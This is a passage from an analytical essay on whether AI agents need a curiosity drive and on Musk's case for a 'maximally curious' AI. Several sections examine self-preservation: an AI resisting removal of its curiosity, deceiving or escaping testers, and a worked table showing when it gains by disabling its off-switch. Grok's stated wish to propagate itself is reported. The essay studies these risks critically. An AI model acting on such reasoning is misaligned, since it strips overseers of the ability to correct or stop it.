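A Bayes-optimal agent collects the most reward it can expect over its lifetime given its initial beliefs, including the reward it collects while it is still learning. Few real agents come close to this, but the idea shows how much exploration can come from task reward alone. Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, explain that such an agent plans over the state of the environment, *s*, and its own belief about the environment, *b*. Without discounting of later rewards, the value of an action *a* is

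*Q*(*s*, *b*, *a*) = E[ *r* + *V*(*s*′, *b*′) ]

where *r* is the task reward for the action, and *V*(*s*′, *b*′) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect afterwards, from its new state and with its new belief. The formula has no term for information. Information can raise an action's value only through *b*′, by helping the agent choose better later.

Suppose one lever always gives 0.6 points. A second lever gives either 1 point every time or nothing every time, with even odds. After pulling the second lever once, the agent knows which lever is better and can use it from then on.

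| Pulls left | Total from the known lever alone | Expected total if the agent tries the second lever first | Bayes-optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Known lever |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Second lever |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.7 | Second lever |

Trying the second lever yields 1 bit of information in every row. With several pulls left, the agent gives up 0.1 points now to get that bit because it expects an extra 0.2 points from each later pull. It won't make the same trade with only one pull left. In this sense, a Bayes-optimal agent places no intrinsic value on information, however much it explores. An agent with an added reward of 0.2 points per bit would try the second lever even on its last pull.

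An agent that explores only as a means to something else may still explore a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to use. It might spend a million years and one galaxy trying different cheesecakes. When further trials no longer promised any real improvement, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and never try another kind.

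*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) scores a policy during training by the best result of several tries rather than the average. Suppose exactly one of two levers gives 1 point, and there is a 75% chance that it is the left one. With a single try, the best policy is always to pull left, which averages 0.75 points. With two tries, of which only the better one counts, always pulling left still averages 0.75, but the best policy pulls left with 75% probability on each try and averages 0.81. This policy explores both levers, although nothing rewards it for learning.

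An agent usually can't retry the same moment of a game, so this agent instead uses its own estimates of what each available action would earn. In a set of simplified Atari games, it scored higher than a standard algorithm with a bonus for acting randomly, and its best results came from a setting equivalent to only 1.2 to 1.4 tries. In Craftax, a larger open-ended game, it did about as well as a carefully tuned version of the standard algorithm. A bonus is therefore not the only way to make an agent vary its actions, though an agent that does so may still fail to reach a distant reward.

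### Exploration by many copies

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in a comment under Soares's post, republished as *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, that animals need curiosity and play because of limits that machines don't share. A kitten has to practise pouncing because nobody can give it a copy of a trained cat's brain. A robot cat could start with a copy of a trained network and adjust to its own body within seconds or minutes, while the kitten would still need at least six months to become competent.

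In Gwern's account, several things could replace curiosity in the individual robot. A large fleet could pool its experience, so that each robot learns from what happens to the others. Designers could train the robots in varied simulations or on records of human behavior, including hours of video of people's mistakes and stunts. Even occasional random actions work surprisingly well when many robots share the results.

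Gwern suggests posterior sampling. Each robot picks one hypothesis at random, with more probable hypotheses more likely to be picked, and acts as if that hypothesis were certain. Suppose 1,000 robots face the two levers above. About 500 pick the hypothesis that the second lever is better and pull it, while the rest pull the known lever. When they share their results, all 1,000 know which lever is better. Gwern compares the robots to closed-minded fanatics, since each follows its own hypothesis until it succeeds or fails, and only the shared model learns from the outcome.

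A trial by one robot could have answered the question for the other 999. The 500 trials lost an expected 50 points in total, compared with 0.1 points for a single trial. Still, the population can expect 200 extra points in every later round, so the waste matters little if many rounds remain.

Gwern thinks curiosity emerges in an agent only when the environment keeps offering something new and the agent can remember what it finds, use it, and live long enough to gain more than it lost by exploring. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested similar conditions. They took Llama 3.2, a language model with three billion parameters, and trained it to estimate the reward from pulling each of three levers. The levers' odds stayed the same for a number of rounds and then changed. The training included no reward for exploring.

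On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is perfect knowledge of the odds, the agent scored 0.70 and posterior sampling scored 0.61 when the odds lasted 30 rounds on average. When the odds changed after every round, the agent scored 0.04, which is indistinguishable from chance. It also did no better than chance when Rentschler and Roberts cut its memory from 1,024 tokens to 32.

When Rentschler and Roberts trained the agent to count only the reward of the current round, it explored the levers about as well as before, which doesn't fit the idea that it explores for the sake of later reward. They suggest that the network's estimates vary in a way that resembles posterior sampling. If they are right, the agent explored without a drive to do so and without calculating what the information was worth. In a gridworld, where reaching the goal took several steps, ignoring later rounds lowered the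 agent's score from 0.67 to 0.41.

The experiment gives some support to Gwern's view, but it provides little evidence about an agent that starts with no knowledge. The model had already learned from text, and it trained on records of random actions that included some rewards. More generally, copying and pooling can spread a discovery only after someone has made it, and if the data come from people, part of the exploration was driven by human curiosity.

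### Starting from nothing

A commenter under Soares's post agrees that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour, but asks, "how do you get there?" The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes develops this objection in the third post of his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, revised in January 2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and act competently across a very wide range of subjects. Byrnes considers a kind of AGI that works roughly as he thinks the brain does. Most of it learns from scratch, and its drives are the rewards that a small built-in part sends to the rest.

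Suppose an AGI of this kind already understands the world well and is trying to invent a better solar cell. Byrnes agrees that it probably doesn't need a curiosity drive. It will have learned that investigating surprises tends to help with inventions, so it can investigate them as a means to its goal. At the start of training, however, it knows nothing about solar cells, experiments or itself. It has no past discoveries to generalise from, so it can't follow the strategy that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Byrnes concludes that designers will have to reward curiosity until the AGI can see for itself what is worth finding out.

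To work out *V*(*s*′, *b*′) in the formula for the Bayes-optimal agent, an agent needs beliefs about what the levers might do and the ability to plan with those beliefs. A new network has neither. It couldn't calculate its expected information gain either, but the designer's code can reward it using a cruder measure. Random network distillation, for example, rewards unfamiliar observations from the first step of training, whether or not the agent understands them.

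Byrnes points out that people seem to have an innate curiosity drive, and that curiosity rewards helped agents succeed at Montezuma's Revenge. This evidence is suggestive but mixed, since random network distillation made almost no difference in Solaris and Pitfall!, where rewards are also rare. Byrnes puts a question mark after the curiosity drive in his list of what general intelligence requires.

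Byrnes also doubts that curiosity would be enough, because it has no direction. An AGI might forever study Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells that produces endlessly intricate patterns. Or it might study the shapes of clouds and ignore people and technology. Newborns seem to have a built-in tendency to attend to faces and speech, and he expects that an AGI would need something similar, perhaps only early in training.

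Zintgraf and colleagues came close to testing whether an early drive is needed. They trained agents on families of related tasks so that the agents could later explore a new task efficiently. In one family, a treasure was hidden in tall grass around a mountain. Climbing the mountain carried a larger penalty than walking through the grass, but from the top the agent could see the treasure and go straight to it. Agents trained without an exploration bonus always learned to search the grass, while those trained with the researchers' method, HyperX, learned to climb the mountain in all ten runs.

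HyperX adds two bonuses to the task reward during training. One uses random network distillation to reward unfamiliar combinations of a state and a belief, and the other rewards errors in the agent's model of the task. Both bonuses shrink as training proceeds, so that the finished agent pursues only the task reward.

Another experiment used a simulated running robot that had to find out whether its task was to run forwards or backwards. It received an informative reward only once it was more than 5 units from its starting point. The best strategy was to run far enough in one direction to find out, then turn round if the direction was wrong. Zintgraf and colleagues gave some agents the correct beliefs about the task at every step, so those agents only had to learn how to act.

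| Agent | Average return |
|---|---|
| Best of six earlier methods, no added bonus | −0.1 |
| Correct beliefs supplied, no bonus | −3.0 |
| Correct beliefs supplied, bonus for unfamiliar places | 639 |
| Correct beliefs supplied, bonus for unfamiliar combinations of place and belief | 824 |
| HyperX, which learns its own beliefs | 820 |

A Bayes-optimal planner that had the same beliefs and also knew how the rewards worked would have left the starting area at once. Without a bonus, the trained agent never learned to leave, because it didn't encounter the rewards that would have taught it to. This is good evidence for Byrnes's claim that an agent may need a drive during training that it can do without later.

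However, the evidence applies to agents that learn by trial and error, and even they don't always need a curiosity bonus. An earlier method without such bonuses had solved two other groups of tasks with rare rewards. Whether an agent needs curiosity evidently depends on how likely it is to find the task reward by chance.

### Switching the drive off

Byrnes thinks curiosity is dangerous in an AGI once it has become powerful. In the tenth post of the series, also revised in January 2026, he imagines an AGI fascinated by patterns in the digits of π. It might wipe out humanity and cover the Earth with supercomputers to calculate more digits.

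Byrnes considers this less serious than some other alignment problems, because designers could probably switch the drive off once the AGI was intelligent enough to seek information as a means to its goals. Losing the drive should eventually make the AGI more capable by removing a distraction. Byrnes therefore agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a mature agent does not need the drive.

It is hard to choose when to switch the drive off. If designers do it too early, the AGI may not yet know what is worth learning and may stop improving. If they wait too long, they have a powerful AGI that wants to satisfy its curiosity even if that harms people. Machine-learning engineers would normally train many versions with different switch-off times and compare the results, but some of those versions might be capable enough to deceive the people testing them or to escape from the test. Byrnes says he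 has no great answer to this.

An AGI's other incentives could make the problem worse. Byrnes points out that many different goals would give an agent a reason to prevent changes to them, since a changed agent would no longer pursue them. By this reasoning, an AGI that wanted to satisfy its curiosity would try to keep it. It would be in the same position as the AI with the titanium cubes, except that the designers would be proposing to remove a goal.

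Early in training, an AGI would be too incompetent to interfere with such a change. Later, Byrnes hopes, it would be corrigible, meaning that it would want people to be able to correct it or turn it off. In between, it could become able to resist before it becomes willing to accept correction. HyperX avoided this problem because its agents understood nothing about their own training.

Switching off a reward also doesn't directly remove what an agent has learned to value. Experiments are needed to determine how long a trained drive lasts after its reward is gone.

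### Starting without a curiosity reward

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, found that an agent can start learning some difficult tasks without a curiosity bonus. They gave a simulated robot arm a single example of the goal state, such as a block in the correct bin, a lid on a box or a peg in a hole. It received no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals to practise on. An arm that moved at random never succeeded at any of these tasks in 75 million steps, so even many arms exploring at random might have had nothing useful to share.

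Liu and colleagues' agent learned which states tend to follow from which actions, and chose the actions whose results seemed to match the goal best. Its objective encouraged it to vary its actions somewhat, but included no bonus for learning or novelty. It first placed the lid after about 3,200 attempts on average, the block after 9,300 and the peg after 15,900. Before that, it learned to move its hand, then push objects, then pick them up. It also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as flipping the lid over. Its exploration slowed once it could reach the goal reliably. The researchers had expected the method to explore badly, and could not fully explain why it worked.

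*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced the exploration to how the agent represents states. At first the agent represents all states almost identically, so they all look like the goal. To predict what follows from its actions, it has to learn to tell the states it visits apart, and as it does, those that haven't led to the goal start to look less like the goal. The agent is then drawn to states it hasn't visited. Once it reaches the goal, the states along that route start to look more like the goal, and the agent repeats the route.

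By editing the agent's representations, they confirmed that this resemblance guides it. When they made part of a maze look like the goal, the agent often made a detour there, even in attempts where it also reached the real goal. In effect, the algorithm produces its own reward for approaching whatever still looks promising.

This reward resembles a novelty bonus, but another test by Bastankhah and colleagues suggests that the agent isn't curious in the sense of wanting information for its own sake. They made all the states in one room look like the opposite of the goal, and the agent avoided the room throughout training and found other routes. An agent with an epistemic drive would have had a reason to explore it.

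These experiments count against the strong claim that designers always have to reward curiosity at the start. They are consistent with a weaker version of Byrnes's argument, since the agent needed optimism about places it hadn't ruled out, rather than just a calculation of the value of information, to lead it to unfamiliar places. The method also needs an example of success to aim for, which designers could provide for putting a block in a bin but not for a solar cell that nobody has invented.

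### What would separate the two views

Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether an intelligent agent without curiosity would give itself a curiosity drive, while Byrnes asks whether an agent that starts from nothing could become intelligent without one. The answer to both questions could be no. They largely agree that a mature agent could seek information purely as a means, so the disagreement is about where learning starts. Gwern's argument is more relevant to that disagreement, because an agent can start with a great deal of knowledge from copied networks and human data. Language models start from human text, but that alone does not show whether they support Gwern's argument.

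An experiment could test whether agents need a curiosity drive early on by training them from random parameters, with no human data or intermediate rewards, in an environment where random action almost never succeeds. Given equal computation, one group would receive no curiosity reward, another would receive it throughout, and the rest would lose it at different times. If Byrnes is right, the first group would remain incompetent, while agents that lost the reward late enough would keep seeking useful information. If the first group became as capable as the others, his claim that an early drive is necessary would be wrong, at least in environments of that kind.

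The researchers would also have to check whether the successful agents in the first group had acquired a drive in some other way. They could offer the agents information that was plainly useless for the task, or access to an unexplored area that clearly couldn't contain the goal. An agent that explored only as a means to its goal wouldn't give up anything to get either.

Repeating the experiment with increasing amounts of human data would test Gwern's argument. If data can replace curiosity, the advantage of agents with a curiosity reward should shrink as the data increase. If the advantage persisted on problems the data didn't cover, Byrnes's argument would still apply to agents meant to discover things people don't know.

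## Whether an AI that wants knowledge would protect or endanger people

Byrnes fears that an AGI with a lasting curiosity drive could wipe out humanity to calculate more digits of π. Elon Musk, who launched the AI company xAI in 2023, thinks curiosity would make a powerful AI safer, because it would want to see what people do next. His critics mostly accept that such an AI might find people interesting, but doubt that it would therefore treat them well.

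### Musk's argument

In a live audio discussion on Twitter in July 2023, Musk said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He said that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity", and that people are probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined.

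Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes more of Musk's reasoning in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk preferred curiosity to explicit moral rules because someone would have to decide whose morality to program. He also worried that an AI with a moral code could flip to the opposite of that code. He said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but didn't think a pause was realistic.

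Musk gave a fuller version of this argument in *Elon Musk*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and for that, Musk says, "You have to be curious and you have to exist." He argues that an AI with this mission would therefore want intelligence to last, spread and take many forms. It would wonder where humanity is heading, so it would want humanity to continue and expand. It would also have to seek the truth, since a deluded AI would only think it understood the universe.

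Musk doesn't expect people to control this AI. He thinks AI may exceed the combined intelligence of all humans within five or six years, and that people will eventually account for less than 1% of all intelligence. At that point, in his view, people can only hope that the AI has good values. He doesn't guarantee that Grok, xAI's language model, will have them. "These things are only probabilities", he told Patel, and understanding the universe is the best goal he can think of.

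### What xAI has published about training

xAI has not published a training method that implements this aim. In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company describes training the model first on a large body of data and then on material chosen to improve particular skills. After that come supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example responses, and reinforcement learning with human and synthetic rewards. If the model shows a harmful tendency such as deception, another language model judges how serious it is, and the reward falls accordingly.

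The company, now doing business as SpaceXAI, gives a similar account in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026). That model's reinforcement learning covered office work, programming, web development and computer-aided design. Neither document mentions an intrinsic reward for learning. The company may have unpublished methods, since Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* marks some details of the company's training data as undisclosed.

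In these documents, truth-seeking means accuracy and honesty. SpaceXAI describes its mission of truth-seeking in terms of correct, recent and verifiable facts, and it uses system prompt instructions to steer Grok towards honesty. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Musk called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors. On SpaceXAI's internal test of unsupported claims, the error rate rose from 0.98% for Grok 4.5 to 1.7% for Grok 4.6. On a test of lying under pressure, the rate rose from 0.67% to 1.9%. But a model could get a perfect score on both tests without any epistemic drive if it answered questions truthfully and never looked for anything on its own.

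Patel asked Musk how xAI would keep a model from cheating to get rewards. Musk described "debuggers" that would trace a mistake to the stage of training that caused it, and if necessary to individual artificial neurons. He also expects future models to learn from reality, for example by designing an engine and testing whether it works. These methods might produce an AI that understands engines very well, but they wouldn't by themselves make it want to understand the universe.

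### Interest and care

Suppose xAI did build such an AI. Alexander points out that scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely benefit. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness. It might make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer as a control group, to compare the two. Or it might keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happened.

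Curiosity alone can't rule out endangering people, because the formula for information gain includes the agent's beliefs and the probabilities of its observations but nothing about anyone's welfare. Suppose an AI already knows that a town will be comfortable with its heating on, but gives the town even odds of surviving a winter without it. The AI would gain 1 bit of information by turning the heating off and 0 bits by leaving it on.

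Patel made a similar point to Musk, saying that people are trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but had instead set up protected zones for them. Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for. Musk said he thought Grok would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would make a point of telling it to.

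The protected zones are weak evidence that curiosity leads to protection, because many of their supporters feel sympathy for chimpanzees, and curious people have also experimented on chimpanzees. Musk's second answer departs from his original argument, because if he has to tell Grok to care about human civilisation, that concern doesn't follow from wanting to understand the universe.

### When the subject becomes familiar

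A curious AI might also lose interest in people. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then went back to experiments such as timing how long a rat would struggle before it drowned. He suggests that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI might find a world of intelligent lizards more appealing.

Musk's argument contains a partial answer, which is that humanity keeps changing. An agent that flips a coin of unknown bias learns less from each successive flip because the bias stays the same. But people invent new languages, machines and forms of government, so an AI that knew everything about people today would still have something to learn from their descendants.

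How much an AI would have to learn about people depends on what it counts as knowledge. An AI that wanted only general laws might eventually understand how societies work and treat the rest of history as chance, so another century of history would teach it almost nothing. An AI that also wanted to know the current state of everything would never run out of questions about people. But it would never run out of questions about the weather either, so it would need another reason to favor people.

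### Cheaper ways to study people

Leaving society intact may be an inefficient way to learn about it. Alexander suggests that an AI could dissect a few thousand people, work out the basic principles, and then simulate people in any situation it wanted to study. It might use crude simulations if they took fewer resources, like those in the computer game SimCity, where citizens are little more than sets of preferences about traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals as an inconvenience, and work with the scans.

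Musk told Patel that an AI that eliminated humanity could build very few additional robots or solar cells and would "lose the information associated with humanity". A figure he gave elsewhere in the interview supports his argument. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy, so an AI that already used all the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth's share to people. That share would probably add very little to the AI's knowledge, so people would be worth keeping even if they were only slightly informative.

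This is a good reply to the fear that an AI would destroy people for their resources, at least once the AI has spread beyond Earth. Before then, people use a much larger share of the resources available to it. The reply is weaker against Alexander's prediction, because the scans would preserve most of the information that Musk says the AI would lose. The AI would lose only what the scanned people would have gone on to do, and it could try to simulate that too.

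Musk could answer with his remark about training, "Reality is the best verifier." An AI that wasn't sure its simulations were accurate would want to check them against real people. That would be a reason to keep some people alive, but not to keep all eight billion or to let them run their own lives, since experimenters usually prefer subjects whose conditions they control.

### More interesting than people

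Patel asked Musk, "Are humans really the most interesting collection of atoms?" Musk said that people are more interesting than rocks. Patel replied that people might still be less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into, and asked why the AI wouldn't prefer robots.

Musk answered that variety matters as well as number. He argued that a few more identical robots would teach an AI almost nothing if it already had a vast population of them, while humanity is unlike anything else it has. Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz raises the same objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. He thinks Musk compares humanity only with dull alternatives, whereas an AI that maximises something would look for the best alternative available.

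Musk could have given a better reply. An AI that designs a million kinds of robot already knows a good deal about them, just as Orseau's knowledge seeker learns nothing from a display it has programmed itself. People came about without the AI's help, so it could learn things from them about the origins of life and minds that it couldn't learn from its own creations. But the same is true of bacteria and octopuses. The AI could also let new creatures evolve in ways it couldn't foresee, and it might find their history more informative than ours.

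An AI that values variety has a reason not to replace people with copies of something it already has, but this doesn't guarantee that it will always prefer keeping people to other uses of Earth.

### Physicists who served bad regimes

Patel also questioned whether truth-seeking leads to good values. He said that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered new physics, but nobody would want that to have made them more and more powerful. Musk replied that the physicists had to seek the truth for their work to succeed, and that working within a system doesn't mean believing in it. By Musk's account, the Nazis put the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun on death row for saying that he wanted to go to the Moon rather than make weapons. Patel pointed out that von Braun then helped them anyway. Musk answered that people who can't escape a system will do their physics within it.

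That answer concedes most of Patel's point. If an engineer can understand rockets and build them for a murderous government, an AI can understand physics and use it for any purpose. Accurate beliefs help an agent get what it wants, whatever that is.

They also make it better at deceiving people. Patel imagined an AI that designs an engine too complicated for anyone to check and earns its reward by lying about the design. Musk answered that physics can't be fooled, since the engine either works or doesn't. Patel replied that the AI can still fool people about what it has done.

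Musk thinks an AI becomes dangerous if its makers force it to lie. He cites HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has to bring its crew to a mysterious object without letting them know about it, so it decides to kill them and bring their bodies there. Mowshowitz thinks the story is about an AI that does what its makers asked for rather than what they wanted.

xAI does train its models not to lie. It reports in the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that training a model to be honest reduces measured deception. On a test that puts models under pressure to lie, xAI found that Grok 4.20 did so 27% of the time, down from 43% for Grok 4. (The lower rates for later models come from a corrected version of the test, so they aren't directly comparable.) An honest AI would be safer in one clear respect, because people could ask about its plans. But this benefit comes from honesty towards people,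 which an AI can have without curiosity and a curious AI can lack.

### The wrong kind of curiosity

Alexander doubts that anyone could train a maximally curious AI, because reinforcement learning rewards actions and many different goals can lead to the same actions. He imagines an AI that discovers Mayan cities in the jungles of Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test of curiosity its designers give it. It could still want any of several things that nobody intended.

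| What the AI wants | Why it looks curious in training | What it might do once powerful |
|---|---|---|
| To know the position of every atom in the solar system | Exploring adds to this knowledge | Empty the solar system, so that there is nothing left to be unsure of |
| To know about the things that exist now | The tests involve things that exist now | Stop people from having children, who would complicate matters |
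| To observe whatever is most complex | People are more complex than rocks | Replace people with random noise |

The last row is the noisy-TV problem on a larger scale. The first row resembles Mowshowitz's objection that an AI could make the universe easier to understand. For example, he writes that an AI that wants to know where humanity will go could answer the question most easily if humanity went nowhere.

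Whether an AI that wants knowledge would protect or endanger people depends on whether it values gaining information or having few unanswered questions. Musk's phrase "understand the universe" could mean either. Suppose an AI has 10 bits of uncertainty about what a town will do tomorrow. It could remove that uncertainty by watching the town, which would give it 10 bits of information, or by destroying the town, which would give it none. An AI that values the information it gains would watch, for the same reason that KL-KSA avoids traps. An AI that wants as few unanswered questions as possible would have no reason to prefer watching, and it might prefer to destroy the town because new questions about it would otherwise arise every day.

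Alexander acknowledges that every AI company has trouble installing the goal it intends, but he thinks Musk's plan for a maximally curious AI makes this harder in some ways. Companies can practise by making today's models follow orders, which customers want, but it's unclear what a maximally curious AI would do in an office. If its makers asked it for help with alignment, it might study insects instead. Missing the intended goal slightly may also be especially dangerous when that goal is curiosity, because an AI with a similar goal might want to vivisect people.

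Alexander also doesn't think that making an AI curious avoids Musk's worry that a moral code might flip into its opposite. If such reversals were common, a curious AI could flip too and come to prefer dull things like moon rocks to people. He sees little evidence that they are common.

### An agent that has to try everything

A theorem about exploration makes these worries more precise. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter study agents that maximise reward and are certain to learn how to do it. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its expected reward and the highest expected reward any policy could achieve from the same position tends to zero with probability one. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, such as BayesExp, only the average gap is guaranteed to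 tend to zero.

Cohen and colleagues' main assumption about the real environment, which they call No Heaven, is that no course of action brings the agent ever closer to receiving the maximum reward for the rest of time. They then prove that if the agent is strongly optimal, every event will, with probability one, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never gets a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with at least some fixed probability.

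The paper's title refers to the case where the event is the agent's own destruction. Either the agent is eventually destroyed or it loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. Incapacitation would severely restrict an agent in the real world. They note that even a pen gives a patient in a mental hospital the means of self-destruction.

The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has jumped off a particular ledge seven times, gained nothing, and never jumps again. Now suppose there is a second environment identical to the real one, except that an eighth jump would bring the maximum reward forever. The two environments look the same until the eighth jump, so the agent would stop after seven jumps in the second one too. It would then miss the maximum reward every time it passed the ledge, and by the No Heaven assumption the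 gap between its reward and the maximum would not shrink to nothing. But the second environment is computable, so the agent's guarantee applies to it and this can't happen. The agent must therefore jump an eighth time, and by the same reasoning a ninth, for as long as it keeps returning to the ledge.

If every jump has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most about 37% over 100 jumps and 0.004% over 1,000. One of the three authors remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He had the sense not to try, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

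The theorem covers any event that the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards would reveal, so it could apply to the death of everyone on Earth as well as to the agent's own destruction. A strongly optimal agent that kept having real opportunities to kill everyone would eventually do it, unless something, such as its own destruction, removed those opportunities first. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because the opportunities may also become too rare to make up a steady share of the agent's time.

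The theorem doesn't specify when any of this would happen, and it doesn't apply to many agents. AIXI, for example, isn't asymptotically optimal and may decide that it has explored enough. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that this time never comes. With later rewards discounted by 10% per step, trying the second action at the very start has a value of at least 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always taking the first. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Trying again then has a value of at most 0.46, so the agent does better to keep taking the first action.

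The theorem also doesn't directly cover an AI that wants only knowledge, because its guarantee concerns reward. It does show that no agent can be guaranteed both to find the best course of action in every possible world and to never do anything irreversible. Cohen and colleagues would give up the first guarantee. Their alternative, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and has a guarantee like BoMAI's, but it plans beyond the current episode. Mentee is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

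### What a curious AI would need

An AI that wants knowledge also has reasons to seek other things. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different terminal goals will pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Musk accepts this for survival, arguing that an AI has to exist to understand anything. Mowshowitz complains that Musk never explains how his plan would avoid the other instrumental goals.

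The same reasoning applies to sensors and computing power. A larger telescope or a faster computer lets an AI carry out experiments it otherwise couldn't, so apart from the cost, more equipment never reduces what the AI can learn. Alexander jokes that a maximally curious AI would take Earth apart to build a really big particle accelerator. People could forbid an experiment, switch the AI off or give it a different goal, so the AI would also have a reason to stop them.

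In one test, xAI asked Grok 4.20 what it would choose to do if it had no duties or constraints. Its answer expressed desires to modify itself, increase its own intelligence, propagate itself and explore the universe. This fits the theory closely, but it is weak evidence about Grok's goals. The model could have learned such an answer from science fiction or Musk's public remarks, and it might not act on it.

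The strength of these incentives depends on how far ahead the AI plans. Suppose an AI learns 10 bits a day, and there is a 1% chance each morning that people will switch it off for good. It could spend its first five days disabling the switch. It would learn nothing during those days and would still face the daily risk of being switched off, but afterwards nobody could turn it off.

| The AI's situation | Expected bits if it leaves the switch alone | Expected bits if it disables the switch |
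|---|---|---|
| Plans 10 days ahead | 94.7 | 47.5 |
| Plans 30 days ahead | 257.7 | 237.7 |
| Plans 100 days ahead | 627.6 | 903.4 |
| Plans 1,000 days ahead | 990.0 | 9,462.4 |
| Plans 1,000 days ahead, but has only 100 bits to learn | 94.7 | 95.1 |

An AI that plans 38 days ahead or less does better to leave the switch alone. One that plans further ahead gains by disabling it, and the gain grows quickly. In the last row, only 100 bits are available to learn, which shrinks the benefit of disabling the switch from more than 8,000 bits to less than half a bit, so even a small additional loss would deter the AI. But unlike a short deadline, a limit on how much there is to learn doesn't eliminate the benefit, because an AI with plenty of time loses nothing by starting its research five days late.

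Designers could therefore make a curious AI safer by giving it a narrow question and a short deadline. That would not suit Musk's purpose, since few goals are as open-ended as understanding the universe. It would also undo his argument for keeping people. Most of what an AI could still learn from humanity lies in humanity's future, and an AI that plans ten days ahead has little reason to care about that future. Planning further ahead would give it more reason to care, but would also make it patient enough to spend five days on the switch.

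### What survives of Musk's argument

Musk has good reason to say that people are more informative than rocks. An AI that valued information and had resources far beyond Earth would have a reason not to destroy humanity merely for its atoms or sunlight, while an AI that cared only about titanium cubes would have no such reason. If those were the only two options, curiosity would be the better choice.

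The argument does not show that people would be free or live well. A curious AI would have reason to keep people as a source of information and to stop them from interfering, and it could do both by confining them to a closely monitored reserve. Musk would probably not dispute the loss of control, since he expects it anyway. But the reserve would be a good place to live only if the AI cared about the people in it. xAI would have to train that concern separately and decide what it consisted of, which brings back the question of whose morality to program.

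Musk's last defence is that trying to give an AI the mission of understanding the universe is better than not trying. Whether that is true depends on what else the AI's makers could try. Alexander admires the goal but objects to making it the whole plan. He would first train an AI to follow orders, so that its makers could order it to be as curious as they liked and order it to stop if it began to hurt people. An AI with curiosity as its overriding goal would have no reason to obey the order to stop.

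## Proposals for AI that understands the world without pursuing goals

Musk and Alexander disagree about what goals a powerful AI should have. Some researchers would rather build an AI that understands the world but has no goals, not even an epistemic drive to understand it better. The idea is plausible because a world model only predicts what will happen, and something else has to decide what to do.

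### A map on a table

Jeff Hawkins, who works on both neuroscience and AI, makes this argument in his book *A Thousand Brains*. He says the neocortex learns a model of the world, while older parts of the brain produce troublesome drives such as greed and self-preservation. He writes that the model "by itself has no goals or values". Byrnes offers a paraphrase of the rest that he admits may be a little unkind. It says that a cortex alone is like a map sitting on a table, and that since Hawkins is trying to copy only the cortex, there is nothing to worry about.

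Byrnes replies that a cortex alone "was never the plan". A map can't invent a solar cell, so anyone who wants an AGI to do useful work will attach a part that supplies motives. The AGI's safety will then depend on how they design that part, which Byrnes says Hawkins doesn't discuss.

He also thinks Hawkins contradicts himself. Elsewhere in the book, Hawkins identifies "we" with the model in the neocortex and describes us as hoping for a better future that the old brain could ruin. But a model without goals can't hope for anything. Byrnes suspects that Hawkins credits the cortex with the motives people are proud of, such as wanting to unravel the secrets of the universe. Byrnes thinks all motives, including curiosity and hunger, ultimately come from the older parts of the brain. If so, a better world model wouldn't by itself make an AI curious. This supports Hawkins's claim about the map,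 but not his conclusion that AGI is safe.

### The parts of Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed plan for a system called Scientist AI. The system has two main parts: a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions.

The world model weights theories much as AIXI does, favouring short ones that explain the data well. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and outputs the probability that the answer is correct, averaged over all the theories by weight. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one puts the chance that a new drug damages the liver at 80% and the other at 2%. The inference machine should output 41%. An ordinary neural network might learn only the second theory and output an overconfident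 2%.

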